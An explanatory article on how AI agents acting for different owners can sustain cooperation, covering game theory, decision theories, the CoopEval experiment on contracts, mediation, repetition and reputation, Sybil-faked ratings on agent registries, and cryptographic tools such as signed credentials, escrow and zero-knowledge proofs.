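# Verification and correlation as grounds for cooperation between AI agents

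## Why an agreement between two AI agents needs something to hold it up

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching, negotiating, ordering or paying. Two agents working for different owners could often make an agreement that benefits both owners, but each owner would gain a little more if its own agent broke the agreement while the other kept it. Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways to solve this problem. Known approaches include contracts that someone enforces, agents that inspect each other's programs, and relying on the fact that two agents of the same make tend to choose alike.

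Firms already use AI agents to negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. In the paper's own experiment, language models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, so reaching an agreement is seldom the hard part. But the negotiations ended once both sides had accepted a contract, and neither side had to carry it out.

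In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models struck 186 deals for 69 of its employees, worth just over $4,000 in all, with no human approving any of them. The employees then met and handed over the goods. They were colleagues, and their employer had promised that the exchanges would go ahead. Agents that act for strangers have no such backing, and according to Anthropic, the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

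Suppose one purchasing agent works for a furniture maker in Lisbon and another for a furniture maker in Hanoi, and each owner wants to try a supplier in the other's country. The agents agree that each will investigate a supplier close to home and send the other a report. Investigating costs the side that does it $1,000, and an honest report is worth $3,000 to the side that receives it. Either agent could instead skip the work and invent a report that looks just as good. If the supplier later disappoints, the side that received the report can't tell whether it was invented or the supplier's failure was bad luck. The agents send their reports at the same moment, expect no further business with each other, and have no court to turn to.

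### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Call doing the work "cooperating" and inventing the report "defecting". The table gives the Lisbon side's payoff first in each cell.

| | Hanoi agent cooperates | Hanoi agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lisbon agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Lisbon agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the Hanoi agent cooperates, the Lisbon agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the Hanoi agent defects, the Lisbon agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so defection dominates cooperation. The Hanoi agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

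Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. The agents' earlier promise doesn't change this, because it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. An agreement to cooperate therefore needs something that changes either the payoffs or what each agent can expect of the other.

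The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, but the game is slightly older than the story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Current language models mostly do defect in a single round. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave the plain one-shot game to nine models, and eight defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

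### The dependence gap

In the table, an honest report is worth 3 to the side that receives it, whatever that side does itself, and doing the work always lowers a side's own payoff by 1. So the Lisbon agent's payoff is the sum of two parts: a gain of 3 if the Hanoi agent cooperates and a loss of 1 if the Lisbon agent cooperates. Some Prisoner's Dilemmas do not split in this way, but simple exchanges do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each own a cap in the colour that the other prefers, and each can keep it or give it away.

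The split makes it easy to work out when cooperation pays. Let *p* be the probability that the Hanoi agent cooperates if the Lisbon agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the Hanoi agent cooperates if the Lisbon agent defects. The Lisbon agent's expected payoffs are:

- from cooperating: 3*p* − 1
- from defecting: 3*q*

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* − 1 > 3*q*, or in other words when *p* − *q* > 1/3.

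The dependence gap is the difference *p* − *q*. The term is this reference's own, introduced to compare very different arrangements, though the underlying comparison of conditional expectations is standard. Kundu and colleagues define a closely related similarity value as the likelihood, from one agent's point of view, that the other would change its strategy in the same way if the first agent changed its own. For an agent considering whether to abandon mutual cooperation, that value equals the dependence gap. Their threshold is 1/2 because their payoffs differ from those used here.

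When *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, the gap is 0.4, and cooperating brings 1.7 on average against 1.5 for defecting. If *q* rises to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.2, and defecting brings 2.1 against 1.7 for cooperating. The Hanoi agent has become more trustworthy overall, but the Lisbon agent no longer has a reason to cooperate. If the Hanoi agent is certain to do its work whatever happens, the gap is zero, and the Lisbon agent does best by taking the honest report and sending an invented one. Confidence in the other side is therefore no reason by itself to keep one's own side of a bargain. The reason depends on how strongly the other side's cooperation is correlated with one's own.

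The threshold of 1/3 applies only when there is no outside penalty or reward. If defectors are reliably fined *f*, the threshold falls to (1 − *f*)/3. Once the fine exceeds 1, cooperating is the better choice even with no gap, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Two sources of a gap

Suppose that the gap between the Lisbon and Hanoi agents is 0.8, far above the threshold. That number could come about in two ways.

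The Hanoi agent may be responding to something that the Lisbon agent is or does. For example, it might inspect the Lisbon agent's program and do its own work only if it finds that the program would too. The link is then causal, because a Lisbon agent that would defect loses the honest report for that reason. Such an inspection is an instance of verification, which means a check whose result depends on whether the agent is one that defects. But if the Hanoi agent inspects the program before the move, the Lisbon agent gets the honest report because it has the right program, so the causal influence belongs to whoever chose or fixed that program in advance.

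Alternatively, both agents may run on the same language model and face the same question with nearly the same instructions. Whatever leads one to cooperate will probably lead the other to cooperate too. The Lisbon agent's choice is then evidence about the Hanoi agent's choice, but has no effect on it. If the Lisbon agent defected, it would face no penalty, and if the Hanoi agent cooperated anyway, the Lisbon agent would collect its 3 undetected. This is called correlation-based cooperation, and whether it makes sense depends on one's theory of rational choice.

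**Causal decision theory** is the view that one should weigh only what one's act brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* applies the theory to two isolated players who know that they think alike, and calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious". For a player who follows the theory, *p* and *q* are both just the probability that the other cooperates, so the difference between them is zero and defecting scores exactly 1 more than cooperating.

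**Evidential decision theory** is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about others. An evidential reasoner puts the ordinary conditional probabilities into the formula regardless of their source, so a gap of 0.8 due to correlation counts as much as one due to inspection.

**Functional decision theory** is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too.

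Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists all accept a causal link between two agents' choices as a reason to cooperate, but they disagree about correlation. Causal decision theorists reject it as a reason, evidential decision theorists accept it, and functional decision theorists accept it only when it arises because both agents compute the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this restriction with an imaginary world in which a lesion gives people both a taste for smoking and a high risk of cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On their account, an evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while a functional decision theorist smokes because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. By the same logic, a record of two agents often making the same choices would not be enough for a functional decision theorist, who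 would also want to know why the choices matched.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin version of the dilemma, two agents who reason identically get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An evidential reasoner cooperates if its own cooperation, compared with its defection, makes it more than 0.001 more probable on the evidence that the other will cooperate. Between perfect twins this difference is 1, so evidential reasoners cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while causal reasoners defect and get $1,000 each. Defenders of causal reasoning reply that each twin got the most available given what the other was going to do anyway. Philosophers have disagreed about cases of this type since Robert Nozick published the first in 1969.

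### What sets AI agents apart

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents, unlike people, can meet exact copies of themselves and can sometimes see how a trading partner makes decisions. Problems that seem academic between people can therefore arise in practice between AI agents. Software is routinely copied, so different people may well send copies or near-copies of one agent to act for them. One agent can sometimes read another's source code before it decides. Someone who has the program can also run it in a simulation to see what it does, then erase its memory and run it again, as often as they like. An agent that knows this cannot be sure, when it chooses, whether the choice is real or part of a test.

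Shared models are already common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Agents on the same model tend to answer alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), people and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Even with no reward for matching, two runs of the same model gave the same answer far more often than two people did. With a reward for matching, the models agreed 72% of the time and the people 31%. When the reward was for giving different answers, copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, against 4% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

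Such figures do not by themselves show a dependence gap. Agents that name the same city may still choose differently when money is at stake, and a high rate of matching is compatible with no gap. Two agents that each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of one another, will make the same choice in 82% of their meetings with a gap of zero. Kundu and colleagues also point out that sharing a model is not enough to make two agents exact copies. They would also need the same numerical compression of the model, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. The purchasing agents in Lisbon and Hanoi have different owners, who have presumably given them different instructions.

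An agent that has a copy of another agent's program may still be far from knowing what that agent will do. The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early discussions of AI safety often imagined elegantly designed agents that any equally capable agent could inspect. The systems that developers actually train are more opaque, like brains. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still mostly don't understand how it works. People share an evolutionary history that helps them judge one another, and independently trained systems may lack even that.

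The cases below start with arrangements people already use: contracts, mediators, repeated dealing and reputation. The next cases cover the checks an agent can make on a stranger today, agents that read each other's programs, agents that simulate each other, and how much each must see of the other for a check to work. The last cases rest on progressively weaker evidence, first a similarity score, then similarity inferred from past behaviour, and finally two agents' belief that they reason alike, though they never interact.

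## Contracts, mediators, repeated dealing and reputation: the CoopEval experiment

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how much language models cooperated in the same games under four arrangements that people use to make agreements hold: signing contracts, handing decisions to a mediator, dealing repeatedly with the same partner, and asking others about a stranger's reputation. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, and reputation produced the least. However, the experiment supplied the enforcement, the honest mediator and the permanent identities, which agents dealing with strangers would have to find elsewhere.

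### How each mechanism changes the choice

Under a contract, an agent that defects pays a penalty. Defecting always earns the Lisbon agent $1,000 more than cooperating, so a penalty of *F* thousand dollars, imposed on defectors with probability *d*, removes the temptation when *dF* > 1. If a check catches one invented report in four, the penalty must exceed $4,000. An honest report may also look invented because the supplier later failed through bad luck. If honest reports bring the penalty with probability *e*, the condition becomes (*d* − *e*)*F* > 1. When an inspector can't tell honest reports from invented ones, *d* equals *e* and no penalty is large enough.

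The penalty can go to the other side. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays its partner 2, and every defection comes to light. The payoffs become:

| | Hanoi agent cooperates | Hanoi agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lisbon agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Lisbon agent defects** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other agent does. Each agent also has a reason to sign, because without the contract both would defect and get 0. The contract binds only if both accept it, and this condition matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 result that payments each player promises on its own do not bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

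A mediator is a third party that can act on an agent's behalf and has announced in advance how it will do so. The mediator needed here cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and if only one delegates, it defects for that agent. If the Hanoi agent delegates, the Lisbon agent gets 2 by delegating, 0 by defecting on its own and −1 by cooperating on its own. If the Hanoi agent acts for itself, the mediator defects for the Lisbon agent, which then gets the same payoff as if it had defected itself. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent delegates too. The mediator works without payments by creating a dependence gap, since it cooperates for the Hanoi agent only if the Lisbon agent has also delegated.

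Repeated dealing lets each agent punish the other later for defecting. In the harshest version, called grim trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that another round follows. An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

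Repetition gives self-interested players a reason to cooperate only if neither side knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in a known final round, so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects there. Its partner expects this and has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Some models follow the first step of this argument. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had models play games that they knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

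Reputation extends the same threat to new partners. Suppose the Lisbon agent now trades with a different agent each time. If every partner looks up its record and refuses to cooperate with a past defector, the threshold for δ remains 1/3. If each partner knows the record only with probability *r*, an agent that always defects gets 3 in its first deal and an average of 3(1 − *r*) in each later one. Cooperating is then at least as good as always defecting when δ*r* ≥ 1/3. If the chance of another deal is 0.8, each partner must have at least a 5/12 chance of knowing about a past defection.

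### A cooperative equilibrium that agents may not find

Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem about the four mechanisms. It applies to any one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. With a contract or a mediator, the players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or reputation if another round is likely enough and, for reputation, if the records go back far enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, which are punishments that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came.

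The proof uses the same kind of threat each time. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. Reputation needs the most information, because an agent that punishes a defector has to defect itself. To tell this punishment from ordinary cheating, the agent's next partner needs to know whom the agent was playing against and what that player had done before. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, for agents that see only a partner's own record or only the last few rounds.

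The theorem does not rule out worse equilibria. Constant defection remains one under all four mechanisms, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating, signing or delegating if its partner never will. The agents' choices therefore depend on what they expect of each other. Suppose the Lisbon agent believes that the Hanoi agent follows grim trigger with probability *x* and otherwise always defects. With δ at 0.8, cooperating from the start brings 10 against grim trigger and −1 against constant defection, while defecting brings 3 and 0 respectively. Cooperating is worthwhile if *x* is at least 1/8. With δ at 1/3, the minimum for a cooperative equilibrium, the same calculation requires *x* to be 1, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the Lisbon agent is certain that the Hanoi agent follows grim trigger.

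Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a language model also has to recognise the cooperative equilibrium, choose it and carry it out correctly. The experiment measured how often models did this.

### The experiment and its results

Six language models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played five games:

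- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a three-player public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that grows by half and then pays out equally to everyone
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers set prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- the stag hunt, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a partner who cooperates.

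The stag hunt served as a check, and the main scores cover the other four games. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1. They ran every combination of models in every game three times, except in the reputation tests, where partners changed every round. In all, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

In the contract and mediator conditions, each player proposed a contract or a mediator, and the players then voted on which proposals to approve. They played under the winning proposal, but a contract took effect only if everyone signed it. In the repetition and reputation conditions, models saw the outcomes of the last three rounds and were told that another round would follow with probability 0.8. With CoopEval's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a probability of only 1/2 is enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

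The experiment tested two variants of reputation. In one, a model saw its new partner's recent games. In the other, it also saw the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, the games of those players' partners, and so on. The scores run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
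| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.227 | not computed |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | not computed |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models but GPT-4o defected almost every time, much as in the one-shot test by Kundu and colleagues.

The last column shows what happens when owners drop models that earn little and copy those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps of this process, starting with equal numbers of each model. They could not simulate it for reputation because partners change every round, leaving no fixed pairings to compare. With no mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, and most of the little cooperation there was disappeared. With a mechanism, selection favoured the models that used it well. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.243 under mediation. It sometimes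 identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

These results are encouraging for anyone designing a marketplace, because commercial pressure would favour cooperation. But the simulation could only change the proportions of six existing models, and could not produce a new agent built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to later work.

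### Why reputation lagged

Repetition and reputation used the same games, the same three-round window and the same chance of another round. The average score was 0.587 with repetition and 0.321 with reputation, where partners changed every round. Adding the partners' histories lowered the score further, to 0.227, even though the theorem's guarantee is strongest for that variant.

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to read a complicated record of past games, work out what it indicates about its partner and decide how to respond, so more history may hinder it. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players'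 intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism.

The models' moves fit this account. They punished defectors, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so an agent had little reason to build a good record.

In theory, cooperation should rise when another round is more likely, because a good reputation is then more valuable. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma with own records only, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. (Mutual defection gives each player 1 in this game, and mutual cooperation gives each 2.) The models evidently did not base their choices on this reasoning about reputation.

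Another possible reason is that the players had no agreed way to interpret a record. One model may treat a defection against a known cheat as justified, while another counts it as cheating. Tewolde and colleagues left each model to judge for itself, and they suggest testing reputation systems with explicit social norms next.

### How well the ranking holds up

The averages hide large differences between games. The scores below put the paper's results for each game on the same scale from 0 to 1.

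| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Reputation comes last in every column, so its place in the ranking looks reliable for these models. The order of the other three is less certain. Most of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two are nearly equal, and in the trust game repetition beats both. Contracts did worst of all the mechanisms in the stag hunt, where they seem to have confused GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

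Each mechanism's score also depends on how Tewolde and colleagues implemented it. Under contracts and mediation, every player made a proposal and voted before the game began, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Proposing and voting for a cooperative contract also shows the other players what one plans to do. Players had no such opportunity under repetition and reputation, so some of the advantage of contracts may come from the preparatory round rather than from the payments. Tewolde and colleagues stress that they compared particular implementations and that different ones could change the ranking of the mechanisms. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read long records better.

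One player can also do badly even when the average payoff is high. A contract moves money between players, and a careless player can agree to give up more than it gains. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when all defect, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Results varied widely between runs, but an owner would want to know about this risk before letting an agent sign contracts.

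### What the experiment took care of

All of these scores come from games in which nobody could cheat on the mechanism itself. The table below lists what each mechanism needs and how CoopEval provided it.

| Mechanism | What it takes for granted | How CoopEval provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who sees what each side did and can make a defector pay | The software added the agreed payments to the scores |
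| Mediation | A third party that both sides trust to act as announced | The software carried out the winning plan exactly |
| Repetition | A partner that comes back, and moves that both sides can see | The software showed each model an accurate history |
| Reputation | A true record, attached to a name that the agent can't shed | Each agent kept a fixed number, such as Agent #10 |

The agents in Lisbon and Hanoi have none of these mechanisms, not even a court to enforce a contract. They could look for a mediator, but it would have to control whether each side really investigates a supplier, since an order to cooperate achieves nothing if the agent can still invent its report. Repeated dealing and reputation have a more basic problem. In CoopEval the history showed each defection, whereas the Hanoi agent can only guess whether a disappointing report was invented. Retaliating after every disappointment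 would also end its dealings with honest partners, but never retaliating would let others cheat without consequence.

Contracts, repeated dealing and reputation all depend on somebody finding out what an agent did. A contract also needs an enforcer, though escrow services and similar tools can partly replace one. Reputation also needs a lasting identity, which is unusually hard to secure for software.

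### New names, copies and changed models

In CoopEval, an agent that defected kept its name, such as Agent #10, in the next round. Outside the experiment, an owner can restart the same program under a new account. If a new name costs *c* and partners trust newcomers, an agent that defects in every deal and changes its name after each one gets 3 − *c* per deal, while an honest agent gets 2. Cheating is therefore more profitable whenever *c* is less than 1, which is $1,000 in the furniture trade.

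Partners can protect themselves by making newcomers earn their trust. They might ask a new agent for one honest report and send an invented one in return. The newcomer then gets −1 instead of 2 from its first deal. This loss of 3 is enough to deter defectors from renaming themselves if the chance of another deal is at least 1/3, but every honest newcomer bears it too. CoopEval's models instead treated partners without a history better than partners that had just cooperated. A defector would have profited from appearing under a new number if the game had allowed it.

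Even a valuable reputation may fail to keep an agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings in business. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers for a fee or steal part of the money in its care and start again with a damaged or new identity. A better reputation raises both its future fees and the amount it can steal.

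In the paper's numerical example, an agent earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles and could steal 70%. If it values next period's income at 90% of income now, a steady stream of business worth 1 per period yields fees worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 in total. That is less than the 0.7 it could steal, so the temptation to steal grows with its reputation. At 95%, the fees are worth 1.2, and a growing reputation makes honesty more attractive. This simple comparison holds when reputations change slowly. A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats makes theft less profitable, but it also ties up honest agents' money, and in the model they respond by putting less effort into the quality of their work.

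When new names are easy to create, an owner can also use them to fake praise. In a Sybil attack, someone uses many invented identities to pass for many independent people. The most extensive evidence about AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of agents that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register or rate an agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to mid-May. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a working service.

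The ratings were even worse. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can do so from another account. Faking a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on each of the other two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probable Sybils. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid rating left. Ratings also had no fixed scale, so one extreme number could distort an average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

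According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of the ratings on these registers had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell from those ratings whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. ERC-8004's designers warned against averaging all ratings without a filter. They expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet.

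Payments are harder to fake than opinions, at least when the money goes to someone else. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Ranking sellers by how much business they do is easy to abuse, because a seller can pay itself from invented accounts.

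Anduin instead starts from the sellers a buyer already pays, looks for their other customers, and then looks for new sellers those customers pay. A fake customer counts only to the extent that it has spent real money with sellers the buyer already uses. In a test with 813 buyers, an attacker would have needed $8,259, about 20% of what those buyers had spent, to reach the top of every buyer's list. Under a simple count of shared customers, the same attack would have cost $358.

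That is a real improvement, but the rating still does not record whether sellers keep their promises. Ramji and colleagues tested whether it predicted which seller a buyer would pay next, not whether that seller then delivered. It ranked the right seller first for nearly a quarter of the buyers. Targeted attacks also remain cheap: reaching the top of the largest buyer's list would have cost $291, while that buyer had spent $12,612. A buyer or seller with no history gets no rating.

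The same data show how little repeated dealing there is in some markets. Over 90 days, 51% of buyer-seller pairs made only one payment. Of the 136,646 buyers active in that period, only 3,656 bought anything from anyone in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have come back under new addresses, but a seller that relies on its memory of past customers would not recognize them.

One remedy is to tie every agent to a person or company that can't disappear as easily. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes requiring each agent to have an unforgeable identifier, bound to its owner's verified legal identity, before it can enter a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) likewise treats a formal identity layer as the foundation for reputation. If partners looked up the owner and not just the agent, an owner with a hundred copies of one agent could no longer let one copy cheat while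 the others kept clean records.

Binding an agent to its owner still does not guarantee that the agent stays the same. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its holder can transfer, along with its ratings. The holder can also change the file that describes the agent and its services. Even under the same owner, the language model behind the identity may change, and the agent may then stop behaving in the way that earned its ratings.

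Affonso measured how large such changes can be by testing 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted several rounds. In games that call for cooperation, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If an owner replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, partners would see the same name, legal owner and record, but the new agent would almost always defect in such games.

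## What an agent can check about a stranger today

The purchasing agents in Lisbon and Hanoi have no record of each other, but each can ask for evidence before it commits. The Lisbon agent has reason to check whether a real company authorised the Hanoi agent, whether that company has put up any money, whether its report is honest, which model is running and how it will behave. Existing tools can establish who the company is and that its money is in place. They are less able to show that a report is honest, and can show very little about how a model will behave.

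*Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the home page of the new Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), opens with a similar meeting. A supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially sound. The records behind these claims are confidential, so the manufacturer's agent can't check the claims. Human auditors do this today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

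### Who authorised the agent

Signed credentials answer this question. A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, called keys. The private key, which its holder keeps secret, produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. The Lisbon agent could proceed as follows:

1. It obtains a certificate in which a company register, or another authority it trusts, has signed the Hanoi furniture maker's public key.
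2. It obtains a credential in which the furniture maker has signed the agent's own public key, along with what the agent may do. The credential might allow it to exchange reports and commit up to $5,000 until the end of the year.
3. It sends the Hanoi agent a fresh random number to sign, which shows that the agent holds the private key now and is not replaying an old message.
4. It checks every signature and looks up whether the furniture maker has since withdrawn the credential.

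If everything matches, the Lisbon agent knows that a particular company gave the holder of this key a particular authority. It still has to trust that the register checked the company and that the company kept its keys from being stolen. The credential isn't evidence that the other agent is honest, since a company can authorise an agent to cheat. But it identifies a company that the Lisbon agent's owner can complain about, or sue if they have access to a court.

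Companies can sign more than credentials. Alvarez (2026), in *GenAI Security*, describes a design in which a company signs every model, file and action of its agents. The signatures can be traced to a master key in a hardware security module, a device built to keep keys from being copied. The design is one engineer's proposal and is not in use.

Signed records can also help settle a dispute after the deal. The startup Action State released open-source tools for this in October 2026, as Gillin (2026) reports in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*. The buyer's side signs a record of what it requested and paid, and the seller's side signs a record of what it accepted and reported delivering. Comparing the two records reveals conflicts and gaps, and a public witness confirms that a record existed by a certain time. Steven Mih, the company's chief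 executive, told Gillin that preserving a record does not establish that it is accurate or complete. Such records could prove that the Hanoi agent sent a certain report on a certain day, but not that anyone had visited the supplier.

### Whether the money is there

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. Suppose each furniture maker pays a deposit that it loses if its report turns out to be invented. Each can then see that the other has paid its deposit and can't withdraw it early. This removes one difficulty with contracts between strangers, which is collecting the penalty.

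Even with a deposit, it is still hard to decide who deserves the penalty. Suppose an inspector recognises one invented report in four and wrongly condemns one honest report in twenty. By the condition for contracts given earlier, the deposit must exceed 1/(0.25 − 0.05) = 5 times the cost of the job, or $5,000 for a job that costs $1,000. With better evidence, a smaller deposit would be enough.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold a deposit and pay it out by fixed rules, so the two sides need no human escrow agent. But they have to trust that the program has no errors and that the blockchain's operators will run it fairly. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operator that assembles the next batch of transactions can profit by looking at the pending ones, simulating the results and inserting its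 own trade just before or after someone else's. An agent whose transaction reveals what it is willing to pay can lose money this way.

A smart contract reacts only to the data it receives. It can confirm that a payment arrived, because the payment is on the same blockchain, but it can't directly check what happens in a factory in Vietnam. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from credibility, because a fully binding commitment may still rely on inaccurate data.

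### Whether the report is honest

Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge and one of CCTI's founders, hopes to supply better inputs with cryptography. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, takes the example of a steel company that wants to prove that it makes its steel with little carbon. A sample of the steel may reveal the process, but not how much carbon went into producing the hydrogen and electricity. However, the company's dealings leave traces that other parties can vouch for:

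- The company downloads its transactions from its bank and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they really came from the bank's website.
- It links each payment to a digital invoice with data on products and emissions.
- It shows from these that it bought a lot of renewable electricity and green hydrogen, and no coke, the coal product that blast furnaces burn.
- It also shows that it isn't reselling another producer's steel.

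The company would rather not show a customer its bank statements, so it uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing the data behind it. Both sides agree on a program that takes the confidential data and returns "true" if the bank's authentication is valid and the payments fit the claim. The company runs this program privately and produces a short mathematical proof that it has data for which the program returns "true". If no such data exist, the company has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes the customer's check.

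The mathematics guarantees that the conclusion follows from the data, but the customer still has to trust the sources of the data. In the steel example, these include the bank and whoever supplied the invoices. Kleppmann also mentions signed readings from trusted sensors, authenticated emails and certificates from inspection bodies, each of which adds someone to trust.

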